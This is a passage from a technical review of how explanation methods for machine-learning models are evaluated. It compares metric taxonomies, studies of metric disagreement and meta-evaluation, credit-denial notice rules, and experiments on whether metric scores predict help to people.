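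The stages are separated because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. Accurate information may be too hard to understand. At the last stage, people may trust a system more simply because an explanation makes its output look justified, so a test of trust alone would show success even if nobody had understood anything.

*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) similarly divides criteria into those for the model, the explanation and the user. Its criteria for the explanation include identity (identical inputs get identical explanations) and separability (different inputs get different ones). Separability is a doubtful requirement because a correct explanation can fail it. For example, if a bank's score is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is the same for every applicant. Nauta and colleagues cite a weaker version that applies only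 to inputs from different populations, but the gradient in this example fails that version too.

### Three questions at once

The VXAI framework (Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) classifies each metric by the properties it measures, the types of explanation it suits, and how much it interferes with the model or data.

Finding the metrics was difficult because authors usually introduce them in papers about new explanation methods and choose their own names for them. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore searched three databases for surveys and followed the references to earlier papers. The database search, last run in January 2025, returned 673 articles, but only 6 of the 362 publications in the final review came from it. Another 39 came from manual searches and colleagues' suggestions, and 317 from following references. The researchers did not look for later papers that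 cite the ones they had found, so the review probably covers older metrics better than recent ones.

The 362 publications contained more than 400 metrics, and each of the 41 groups combines metrics that work in similar ways. The largest group, comparison with a known answer, has 119 references. Removal of features in order of importance has 75, and explanation size has 51. The median group has 5 references, and eight groups have only one. These counts measure how often someone proposed a version of the metric, not how often people use it.

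VXAI sorts metrics by seven properties. Two of them, parsimony and plausibility, concern the reader. The other five are technical: fidelity, continuity, consistency, coverage (whether every input gets an explanation) and efficiency (how quickly and widely the method works). Fidelity has the most groups of metrics, with 18 that address it directly, followed by plausibility with 12. Coverage and consistency have two each. Efficiency has only one, but that does not mean it is measured badly, since a clock is enough to measure computing time.

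The framework calls the third dimension "contextuality" and gives it five levels:

| Level | What the evaluator does | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Examines only the explanation and the input | 13 | Counting the features in an explanation |
| II | Observes the model's outputs or internal activity | 13 | Checking that a counterfactual example is valid |
| III | Changes the input and runs the model again | 7 | Deletion curve |
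| IV | Changes or retrains the model | 6 | Weight randomization |
| V | Uses specially prepared data or models | 2 | Networks with hand-set weights |

Fidelity metrics occur at every level, but stability metrics occur only at levels III and IV because they require changing the input or the model. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend levels I to III for checking the explanations of a particular system, and levels IV and V mainly for researchers assessing an explanation method in general. For example, an outside auditor of a bank's model could query it with altered applications but could not retrain it.

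The levels do not follow a single scale, because the first four describe what the evaluator examines or changes, while the fifth describes what must exist before the evaluation. The pointing game is at level V because it needs annotated images, but it changes neither the model nor the input. If a suitable dataset is available, it is easier to run than any level IV metric.

Coverage of the different types of explanation is uneven. Dembinsky and colleagues counted the groups that someone had already used for each type, and then added those that they thought could be adapted:

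| Type of explanation | Groups with published use | Including possible adaptations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, including counterfactual ones | 15 | 25 |
| Surrogate models | 11 | 21 |
| Concepts | 6 | 22 |
| Written text | 2 | 17 |

The two groups of metrics for written text are stability under small changes to the input and comparison with a reference answer. The papers cited for them do not include the word-insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues (2023), the edits to written reasoning by Lanham and colleagues (2023) or OpenAI's simulator score for labels, so the figure of two understates what was available even when the search ended. Some of the missing tests would fit the scheme easily, since inserting a word or a hint is an input change at level III. Editing a model's reasoning is harder to place because the reasoning is both the explanation and an input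 to the answer that follows.

### Different names and shared names

The table shows the closest terms in four of the schemes. A dash means that the scheme has no separate category.

| Meaning | Interpretability and fidelity | Co-12 | Quantus | VXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate about the model | Soundness | Correctness | Faithfulness | Fidelity |
| Leaves out nothing important | Completeness | Completeness | – | Fidelity |
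| Similar for similar inputs | – | Continuity | Robustness | Continuity |
| Same when the method runs again | – | Consistency | – | Consistency |
| Short or concentrated | Parsimony | Compactness | Complexity | Parsimony |
| Matches people's expectations | – | Coherence | Localization | Plausibility |
| Applies widely | Broadness | – | – | Coverage |
| Quick to compute | – | – | – | Efficiency |

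Using the same name for different properties causes more trouble than leaving a property unnamed, because readers have no warning that the meaning has changed. In a philosophical account that Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez summarize, "factual accuracy" means how detailed an explanation is, and the explanation is assumed to be true. Replacing an exact salary with a range therefore lowers the explanation's factual accuracy.

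Similar names can mislead specialists as well. The metric Sensitivity-n removes n features from the input and checks whether the drop in the output equals the sum of their attributions. Speith and Langer list it as an example of sensitivity to scrambled model parameters, although it does not change the parameters.

The disagreement over "consistency" is partly about definitions. Dembinsky and colleagues count the Co-12 among the schemes that wrongly require similar explanations for different models. But part of the requirement set by Nauta and colleagues covers only explanation methods that use just a model's inputs and outputs, applied to two models whose outputs match on every possible input. Such a method cannot tell the models apart, so it meets that part of the requirement automatically, apart from chance variation between runs.

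Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025, including those by Zhou, Nauta, Dembinsky and their respective colleagues. They report that papers use the same name for different metrics and refer to a single property by several names. Their main evidence is a 2024 survey by Pawlicki and colleagues, which covered close to a hundred metrics and found both problems. Researchers can also disagree about how many evaluation methods a survey contains. Gipiškis and Kurasova count 29 in the review by Nauta and colleagues, while Dembinsky and colleagues count 28.

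They also identify five recurring faults in how researchers report metrics:

- Authors introduce a metric without stating which property it measures.
- They report results without the setting in which those results hold.
- They seldom test how sensitive or stable the metric itself is.
- They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
- Many provide no code.

Gipiškis and Kurasova do not estimate how common each fault is or explain how they chose the eleven surveys. Dembinsky and colleagues list 30 earlier reviews, so the choice of eleven may have affected the findings.

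### Four metrics in five schemes

The next table places four familiar metrics in each scheme. A dagger marks a place inferred from the scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Deletion curve | Explanation size | Weight randomization | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and fidelity | Soundness† | Parsimony | Soundness† | None† |
| Co-12 | Correctness† | Compactness† | Correctness† | Coherence† |
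| Quantus | Faithfulness† | Complexity† | Randomization† | Localization† |
| Stage of explanation | Information† | Understanding | Information | Information† |
| VXAI property | Fidelity | Parsimony | Fidelity | Plausibility and fidelity |
| VXAI level | III | I | IV | V |

The deletion curve is the easiest metric to classify, because every scheme that sorts metrics by property counts it as a test of how accurately an explanation describes the model. The schemes differ only in what they call that property.

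Explanation size falls into different categories because Speith and Langer classify it by its purpose, while the others classify it by what the program counts. People want small surrogate models because they hope to understand them. But Speith and Langer admit that size is an unreliable sign of understanding, and they cite a finding that some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones. Listing size under "understanding" could therefore make readers trust it too much as a measure.

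Quantus puts weight randomization in a group named after it, while VXAI lists it under fidelity with the deletion curve. Both placements are reasonable, but an evaluator who picks only one fidelity metric from VXAI's list could end up with weight randomization, which is the weaker test. Random noise seeded by the model's weights would pass it perfectly but do poorly on a deletion curve if the model depended on only a few features.

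The schemes differ most on where to place the pointing game. The scheme of Zhou and colleagues has no property for agreement with people's expectations, so the pointing game does not fit in it. In VXAI, it belongs to a group of metrics that compare explanations with a known answer of any kind. Of that group's 119 references, 69 use human annotations, which test plausibility, and 50 use artificial data, which can test fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues explain this difference in the text but give the whole group both labels, so someone who looks up fidelity metrics will find the pointing game among them. If the group were split, each part would have one main property, and ordered removal, with 75 references, would become the largest group.

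### Property or procedure

Classifying metrics by the property they measure suits someone who knows which quality matters for a task. Grouping them by procedure helps identify shared weaknesses, because metrics that work in similar ways tend to fail in similar ways. For example, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and infidelity can all give misleading scores when removing features produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on, a problem readers can't infer from a label such as "fidelity".

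Quantus mixes the properties that metrics measure and the procedures they use in one list of categories, which forces arbitrary choices. For example, a metric that checks whether attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline could be classified as axiomatic because of its procedure or as a faithfulness metric because of what it tests. Dembinsky and colleagues classify such metrics by the property they measure and record procedure separately, through the 41 groups and the five levels. This arrangement is better, provided that each group contains only one kind of evidence.

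Researchers also disagree about whether a metric should be assigned one property or several. Dembinsky and colleagues criticize earlier schemes for often allowing only one. In their own scheme, nine of the 41 groups contribute to two properties. Zhou and colleagues had already assigned more than one property to four of their 17 metrics.

An extra label for a metric is useful only if the metric's score supports it. One group of metrics in VXAI changes the features that an explanation treats as unimportant, produces a new explanation and compares the two. Dembinsky and colleagues classify this group under stability and partly under fidelity, reasoning that if the explanation stays the same, it must have captured the relevant features.

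The loan applicant is a counterexample to this. Her leave-one-out values for salary, savings and record are (0, 0, 0.2), so salary and savings appear unimportant. Setting both to zero lowers her score from 0.9 to 0.3, but her leave-one-out values are still (0, 0, 0.2), because only the record is left to remove. The two explanations are identical, even though the first gave no weight to the features responsible for most of her score.

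### Correctness and completeness

Nauta and colleagues separate correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"), and Zhou and colleagues likewise separate soundness from completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues combine the two properties as fidelity. They accept that the two differ in theory, since a heatmap can mark one relevant region and miss others, or mark every relevant region along with irrelevant ones. But they argue that metrics cannot reliably test one without the other.

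An evaluator who knows which features a model uses can easily separate an explanation's correctness, measured by precision, from its completeness, measured by recall. Suppose that a model uses salary, savings and record. An explanation that names only salary has a precision of 1, because the model uses every feature named, and a recall of 1/3, because the explanation omits two features. An explanation that names all three plus age has a precision of 3/4, because the model does not use age, and a recall of 1.

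Removal tests do not cleanly separate correctness from completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues describe removing the most important features first as a test of correctness, and removing the least important first as a test of completeness. For the loan applicant, however, the rationale {salary} does badly on the supposed test of correctness only because it leaves out savings. The rationale {salary, record} preserves the full 0.9, so it passes the supposed test of completeness even though it also leaves out savings.

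The case for merging the properties is therefore good for removal tests but weak for tests with a known answer. Merging also has a drawback for users, since a single fidelity label does not help them choose a metric that fits their needs. Subhash and colleagues' loan applicant needs a list without false entries, while their scientist needs one without omissions.

Researchers also define "completeness" differently. According to *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, a surrogate model is always complete because it provides enough information to compute an output for any input. Nauta and colleagues distinguish output-completeness (agreement with the model's outputs) from reasoning-completeness (how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes). A surrogate that imitates only the outputs may have high output-completeness,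 but it is their example of the lowest extreme of reasoning-completeness. Zhou and colleagues classify agreement between a surrogate and its model under soundness and clarity.

### Properties that need people

Comparing the Co-12 with VXAI shows which properties each treats as measurable by a program. VXAI merges six of the Co-12 properties into three: correctness and completeness become fidelity, compactness and covariate complexity become parsimony, and coherence and contrastivity become plausibility. It keeps continuity and consistency and adds coverage and efficiency. Nauta and colleagues deliberately left computing time out of the Co-12 because it does not directly affect the quality of an explanation.

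Four of the Co-12 properties have no counterpart in VXAI. Dembinsky and colleagues omit controllability because the only available way to measure it involves users, and context because it depends on what a particular user needs. They omit composition because they regard it as a description of the explanation's format. A program could check confidence by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes, but they leave it out because they see a probability as additional information that would need its own evaluation.

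Some of the remaining properties also depend on people. A program can compute a plausibility score without human subjects, but often only because people marked the images or texts earlier. Parsimony is a proxy for a reader's effort. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that scores for these two properties cannot replace studies of whether people find an explanation clear or helpful. They would generally put fidelity first when properties conflict, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, because an explanation that is easy to read but wrong about the model defeats its purpose.

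Zhou and colleagues propose using computed scores to select a few promising explanations for a study with people. The empty category in Speith and Langer's scheme also supports this limited use, since they found no computed metric for trust or usefulness. Tests in which one language model predicts another's answers would fall under understanding, next to model size, if one accepts the predicting model as a substitute for the reader.

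### The Evaluation Card

Gipiškis and Kurasova do not propose another classification. They want anyone who introduces a metric to publish a standard form with it, the XAI Evaluation Card, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish to document AI models. It has twelve fields:

| Section | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name; properties measured; level of evaluation (functional, human or application) |
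| Scope | Type of model, data and explanation; assumptions |
| Validation | Available code; evidence that the metric works; gaming risk; known failures |
| Relationships | Related metrics; what to do when they disagree; limitations |

Their completed card for the deletion curve gives details that the property label "fidelity" leaves out. Under assumptions, it lists the need for a meaningful baseline that does not "artificially break the model". It also lists comprehensiveness as a similar metric and notes that the deletion curve may disagree with faithfulness correlation. If deletion and insertion conflict, the card recommends deletion for uses that require identifying the features a model cannot do without, such as a safety audit.

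To encourage adoption, Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops and adding the card to existing conference checklists. Language models could fill in factual fields such as the type of data, while authors would write the fields that need judgment. Gipiškis and Kurasova did not test whether the card improves reporting. They concede that it cannot settle whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another, though authors filling it in are asked to refer to the definitions they used.

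The completed example reverses the direction of the deletion score. It describes a high score as a success and says that redundant features can make the score "artificially low despite a good explanation". In RISE, which the card cites as the source of the metric, a smaller area under the deletion curve is better, and redundant features make the area larger. The card does nothing to prevent this error because it has no field for the metric's formula or for whether a high or a low score is better.

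## Why metrics disagree and how metrics are themselves tested

Two metrics for the same property can rank explanation methods in opposite orders, as happened with the loan applicant's approval score. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a small image classifier, where the plain gradient ranked first of three explanation methods on one faithfulness metric and last on another. Anyone acting on such results needs to know whether one of the metrics is faulty or they measure different things.

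### The LATEC benchmark

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, measured disagreement with a benchmark called LATEC. They applied 17 explanation methods to images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe an object's surface), using three datasets and three models for each kind of input. They scored the explanations with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for stability and three for simplicity. This made 7,560 combinations in all.

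Raw scores from different metrics have different units, so Klein and colleagues compared ranks. If metrics agree about an explanation method, they should give it similar ranks. A rank picked at random from 1 to 17 has a standard deviation of 4.9. Klein and colleagues used Levene's test, which compares variances, to check whether a method's ranks varied significantly less than that. They set the significance threshold at 0.1, so random ranks would pass about 10% of the time.

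For four methods on images (occlusion, gradient times input, ScoreCAM and DeepLIFT), the ranks passed the agreement test in only about 27% of cases, slightly better than chance. The metrics may still have agreed moderately in some of the other 73%, because a test on three or six ranks can easily miss moderate agreement. For three other methods, the ranks passed in a large majority of cases.

The faithfulness ranks for images, pooled over datasets and models, show what the two situations look like:

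| Explanation method | Best rank | Worst rank | Median rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP attention | 1 | 17 | 6 | 6.0 |
| LIME | 9 | 17 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8 | 17 | 15 | 2.7 |

LRP attention, which combines relevance propagation with a transformer's attention weights, came first on three metrics and last on sufficiency. Kernel SHAP is one of the three methods that usually ranked similarly across metrics, and its ranks were poor. Klein and colleagues ran it and LIME with only ten altered inputs per explanation, far fewer than the image patches to be scored, so the poor ranks may reflect that setting more than the methods.

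No particular dataset or model was responsible for the disagreement, since the average spread of ranks was about the same for all of them.

Klein and colleagues object to the usual averaging of normalized scores from a few metrics, because a single odd metric can dominate the average. Instead, for each metric, they take each explanation method's median score on every pairing of dataset and model, average these medians, and rank the methods by the result. They then report each method's mean and median rank across metrics, along with the standard deviation to flag disagreement among the metrics.

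The scheme still depends on which metrics go into it. At least five of the 11 faithfulness metrics remove parts of the input in order of importance, so a method that suits that procedure benefits at least five times. For 3D scans, three faithfulness metrics ranked all 17 methods in the same order, and 12 of the methods came out in the same order as the rows of the results table. Software that ranked tied or missing scores by their row position would produce this pattern. Whatever the cause, the mean rank counts the same ordering three times.

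Agreement between metrics can also mislead. The three simplicity metrics hardly ever disagreed. On images, all of them ranked LRP first, DeepLIFT second and Integrated Gradients third, while Grad-CAM averaged 12th and its successor Grad-CAM++ 14th. Klein and colleagues doubted this ranking because Grad-CAM's heatmaps look more compact and less noisy than most. They suspect the cause is that simplicity metrics ignore the position of pixels, as described earlier. LATEC even implements effective complexity as a count of values above a threshold, although Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez had defined it through the model's output. The three metrics are therefore so similar that they would agree even if their shared idea of simplicity were wrong.

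### Two faithfulness metrics on tabular data

Pereira and colleagues found a similar conflict on tabular data. For the models with F1 scores of 90 to 95%, the faithfulness estimate clearly ranked feature ablation first, Kernel SHAP second and LIME last. Selectivity removes features in order of importance, and lower scores are better. Feature ablation scored 0.53, LIME 0.54 and Kernel SHAP 0.57, which put Kernel SHAP last, though the differences were tiny. Pereira and colleagues suggest that selectivity is the fairer comparison because feature ablation overlaps with the faithfulness estimate.

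Scores on most of the metrics also rose with the number of features in the dataset. The correlation was 0.71 for entropy, whose maximum depends on that number, and weaker for the others. A metric's average score across datasets therefore partly reflects how many features those datasets had.

### Reliability tests from psychology

Psychologists have long had to judge tests of qualities they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A test must be reliable to be valid, but it can give consistent results while measuring the wrong thing.

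*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to faithfulness metrics. It treated the network as the person being tested, the explanation methods as the tests and the images as the raters. The experiment used one network, 10,000 small photographs, four explanation methods and an edge detector whose output does not depend on the network.

One check measures whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

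α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the order is the same on every image, and 0 means the orders agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues' highest value was 0.48, for AOPC after 100 removals with the average colour as filling, so the ranks on different images disagreed about half as much as random ones would. Leaving out the edge detector, which was easy to rank, lowered alpha to 0.37. Also filling the gaps with random colours instead of the average lowered it to 0.13.

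An accurate metric can have a low alpha. One explanation method may really be better on images of frogs and another on images of trucks, so the metric's ranking would change from image to image. Low values do show, however, that an average over thousands of images poorly predicts which method will do best on the next one.

Another check correlates the scores of different explanation methods across images. Tomsett and colleagues count a high correlation in the metric's favour, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts their approach. This requirement is doubtful because some images lose their label after almost any change. A metric that measured only this fragility would give perfectly correlated scores without measuring anything about the explanations.

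The last check compares the metrics with one another. For each explanation method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated AOPC with a metric that removes one pixel at a time, and the correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. The ranking of the methods by AOPC also reversed when they removed the least important pixels first instead of the most important. In that order, the edge detector was among the best and gradient times input was the worst.

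They trace the reversal to two causes. Edge detectors give flat areas of colour low importance, and painting over a flat area removes little information. SHAP and gradient times input give some pixels negative values, and the reversed order removes those first. On images that the network classified with high confidence, this made both methods look worse than random removal. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random. So the two removal orders test different things, and their conflict is not just noise.

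Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network show only that metrics can be unreliable. They recommend that researchers repeat the checks on their own model and data.

### Testing metrics with small and large disturbances

Testing metrics is called meta-evaluation. The simplest version checks whether a metric scores real explanations differently from random ones. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) includes this check in a benchmark of nine metrics on about 50 tabular datasets. It generates random attributions within the range of values that a real method produced, then compares their scores with the real method's.

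Hedström and colleagues reason that nobody can check whether a metric's score is right without a correct explanation to compare with. Their procedure, MetaQuantus, therefore checks how the score behaves when the input or the model changes. A good metric's score should barely change after a minor disturbance but should respond to a disruptive one. A disturbance is minor if the model's predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. To disturb the model, they multiply every weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 (minor) or 2 (disruptive). To disturb the input, they add weak or strong noise to the pixels.

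After each disturbance, they produce new explanations and score them again. Four numbers, each from 0 to 1, summarize the result:

1. **Steady scores:** the average p-value of a test for a difference between scores before and after minor disturbances.
2. **Steady ranks:** the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after minor disturbances.
3. **Changed scores:** 1 minus the average p-value after disruptive disturbances.
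4. **Worse scores:** the share of scores that get worse after disruptive disturbances.

The overall score is the average of the four. The table gives results for ImageNet photographs, averaged over disturbances to the input and to the model. Pixel flipping is a deletion test.

| Metric | Steady scores | Steady ranks | Changed scores | Worse scores | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
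| Weight randomization | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Pointing game | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Faithfulness correlation failed most clearly, with a score of 0.34. Hedström and colleagues ranked three explanation methods in this experiment, and randomly shuffling three ranks leaves a third of them in place on average. The metric's ranking was therefore no more stable than a random one after a disturbance too small to change the prediction. The metric relies on a random sample of feature sets, so sampling noise may be a large part of the problem.

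The pointing game has the opposite fault. Its score hardly changes when the model or input is severely disrupted. Hedström and colleagues explain that if the marked object fills most of the picture, almost any heatmap will have its highest value inside that object. The pointing game did better on a dataset with smaller marked regions.

The overall score needs careful reading because even a very steady metric will usually score only about 0.5 for steadiness. When a disturbance has no systematic effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average about 0.5. A useless metric that gave every explanation the same score would get 1 for steadiness and 0 for reacting (counting identical scores as a p-value of 1). That averages to 0.5, slightly more than faithfulness correlation scored.

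It is also unclear why a metric's score should get worse after disruption. The explanation method runs again on the altered model, and a good method should describe that model just as accurately. If someone scrambled the weights in the loan formula and recalculated the Shapley values, the values would still add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score, so they should still pass the completeness test. The problem is even clearer for entropy, because a ruined model can easily have simple explanations. Entropy's 0.17 for worse scores is therefore not evidence against it as a measure of simplicity.

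Without ground truth, meta-evaluation can show that a metric is too noisy for ranking or too insensitive to detect a broken model, but, as Hedström and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show that a steady and sensitive metric measures faithfulness. Tests on explanations of known quality, such as Zaman and Srivastava's tests for written explanations, come closer to showing this, but only for the models and facts they cover.

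### Three readings of the disagreement

If two reliable metrics still conflict, Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons. The loan applicant's rationale {salary} can illustrate all of them:

| Reason for disagreement | Example | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival concepts of faithfulness | One evaluator considers the model's internal steps, the other only its outputs | An argument about what faithfulness is |
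| Different specifications of one incomplete requirement | One checks whether the score falls without the salary, the other whether the salary alone keeps it high | The purpose of the explanation |
| Errors in measuring one target | Both want the average over all removals, but they sample different ones | More samples or a better procedure |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflicts among the eight metrics they studied are mostly of the middle kind. They say faithfulness is a form of accuracy, which can be judged only against a definite claim. A map, for instance, can be accurate about distances and wrong about heights. An evaluator can use weight randomization to reject an explanation without knowing its claim, because any explanation that ignores the model is unfaithful. But the test cannot confirm that an explanation is accurate. For that, the evaluator has to know what the explanation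 is supposed to be accurate about.

They next assume that attributions and rationales have no definite meaning. The rationale {salary} could mean that the score depends on the salary or that the salary is enough to support the score. For this applicant, the first reading is false and the second is roughly true.

Many attributions arguably do have an exact meaning. Shapley values, for example, are defined by a formula, so in that sense a correctly calculated one cannot be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that an attribution has meaning only relative to assumptions such as the baseline, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. This would make the meaning clear to readers who know the definition, but a loan applicant who reads "salary: 0.3" will probably take it to mean something else. Shanklin and colleagues are concerned with what people use the explanation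 to assert.

The next step in the argument is that purpose and use must supply the missing claim, because the general requirement of accuracy does not. This step is the weakest, for two reasons. First, the same explanation may serve an applicant, a regulator and a programmer, whose purposes differ. Second, a developer could describe the purpose so as to favour whichever metric gives the best score. Shanklin and colleagues address the second problem by requiring reasons for each choice, but they have no general answer to the first.

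Shanklin and colleagues support the argument by rewriting all eight metrics in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and AOPC, for example, differ only in the altered inputs they use. Each rewritten metric ranks explanations in the same order as the original, so the metrics differ in what they define, not in how well they estimate it. All eight also score an explanation using the model's outputs, which Shanklin and colleagues take as evidence of a shared concept.

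That last piece of evidence results partly from how Shanklin and colleagues define their common form. It admits only metrics that use the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so it leaves out ROAR and any test of internal workings. Someone who thinks that a faithful explanation must describe the model's actual steps has a different concept of faithfulness, and the loan applicant's purposes will not settle that dispute. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to metrics of this type for attributions and rationales.

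Metrics can disagree for several reasons at once. The results for faithfulness correlation in MetaQuantus look like measurement error, while the reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found between removal orders looks like a difference in specification. An evaluator can start by repeating each metric with new random samples. If a metric's results differ between repeats about as much as they differ from the other metric's results, the evaluator does not yet need a theory of what faithfulness means to explain the disagreement.

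### What the law on credit denials settles

Shanklin and colleagues show how a setting can narrow the choice by returning to the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the act, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored and include every principal reason. The law thus requires faithfulness but does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons.

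The choice of reference profile can change the notice in the Wells Fargo procedure, which picks the reasons by their Shapley values. Suppose a score adds one point for each year of credit history and one for each $1,000 of savings, and nine points are enough for approval. An applicant has two years of credit history and $1,000 of savings.

| Reference profile | Shortfall in history | Shortfall in savings | Main reason |
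|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years, $3,000 (9 points) | 4 | 2 | History |
| 8 years, $12,000 (20 points) | 6 | 11 | Savings |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the threshold. A notice explains why the lender rejected an application, so the comparison should be with what approval requires. Congress also wanted applicants to learn from notices where they fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the threshold exaggerates the shortfall. One of the official examples uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

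These reasons favour one choice but don't require it. Another official example compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, so the law permits a reference unrelated to the threshold. Closeness to the threshold doesn't determine a single reference either, because a profile with three years and $6,000 also has exactly nine points and would make savings the main reason. Averaging over real applicants avoids having to pick one profile.

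The setting does not determine how to treat combined effects, such as the 4 points of risk that arose only from a short credit history and heavy use of credit together. Shapley values split these effects evenly, which makes sense if "principal reasons" are the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. But lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the notice does not refer to shares. The aim of helping people correct errors is a reason to choose the factor whose correction would help most, but it gives no general rule, since removing factors one at a time also has faults. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking must justify it in light of this aim.

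### Averages, ranks or separate scores

Whether to combine the scores also depends on why they disagree. Averaging is appropriate for repeated measurements of one target, such as the same metric with different random samples, because the errors tend to cancel out. Averaging comprehensiveness and sufficiency is much harder to defend, because the result shows neither whether the model needs a feature nor whether that feature is enough.

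Averaging metrics also requires a common scale. Infidelity has no upper limit, while a correlation cannot exceed 1, so the metric with the larger numbers will dominate the average unless the evaluator rescales the scores. Rescaling them by the best and worst methods in the comparison makes each method's result depend on which others were included.

Converting scores to ranks removes the units but keeps that dependence, as the results of Pereira and colleagues show. They found that feature ablation was more faithful than LIME, but LIME was more stable. If only these two methods are compared, each ranks first on one metric and second on the other, so they tie. Kernel SHAP falls between them on faithfulness and below both on stability. Adding it moves LIME down to third on faithfulness, so feature ablation now wins with an average rank of 1.5 against LIME's 2, although neither method's scores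 have changed.

Ranks also don't show the size of differences. On selectivity, LIME ranks one place below feature ablation because of a gap of 0.01, and a gap of 0.5 would have the same effect. Klein and colleagues' standard deviation shows when a middling average rank comes from a mix of first and last places, but a reader still has to look at the separate ranks.

Separate scores avoid these problems, and they are enough for a decision when one explanation is at least as good on every relevant metric and better on at least one. Otherwise, someone has to decide which metric matters more. Gipiškis and Kurasova's Evaluation Card has a field for advice on this. For a credit notice, a lender could require a minimum level of stability and then choose the explanation that scores best on the faithfulness metric that fits the notice's purpose. This keeps the value judgment visible instead of hiding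 it in the weights of an average.

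## Whether good scores predict help to people

A metric that fits the purpose of a credit notice may still fail to pick out the notice that applicants understand best. Anyone who uses functional scores in place of tests with people relies on three assumptions:

- Explanations with better scores help people more, at least where someone has checked.
- The same is true for explanation methods, tasks and users that nobody has checked.
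- It stays true once developers optimize their explanations for the score.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted evidence that a proxy was linked to benefits for people before researchers relied on it. Later experiments provide some support for such a link, but much less for expecting it to hold in new settings or when explanations are optimized to score well on the proxy.

### Scores and performance on the same explanations

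In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw the label and the network's confidence in it, and most also saw an explanation, such as a heatmap. For photographs that the network had labelled correctly, the researchers correlated participants' accuracy with three measures of how well the heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a second heatmap method on both collections.

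These figures probably understate the link, because the study collected only about two answers per heatmap. If participants' true accuracy averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between photographs, then having two answers per heatmap would shrink a true correlation of 0.35 to 0.22. But noise of that size could not hide a strong link. The three metrics measure plausibility, so the results do not cover faithfulness metrics such as deletion.

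The same study included a control condition that bears more directly on faithfulness, in which participants saw maps from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the network. On ImageNet, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw real attributions, so the maps made without the network were about as useful for this task.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether deletion scores predict how much explanations help people. Their 1,150 participants studied images with a model's labels, in most cases alongside heatmaps, and then predicted its labels for new images. They saw no heatmaps during the test, so a heatmap could not give away the answer. The experiments covered six attribution methods and three tasks. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best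 deletion scores were the least useful.

Colin and colleagues warn that focusing on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. Their evidence is too weak to support this warning, because each task compares only six methods, and a correlation across six points must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The six methods also produce very different-looking heatmaps, which could hide any effect of faithfulness.

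In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they fill in missing features, and displayed them all in the same way. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The table shows four versions. Its last three columns are odds ratios. A value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation, except in the clarity column, where the comparison is with the average explanation.

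| Missing features filled with | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
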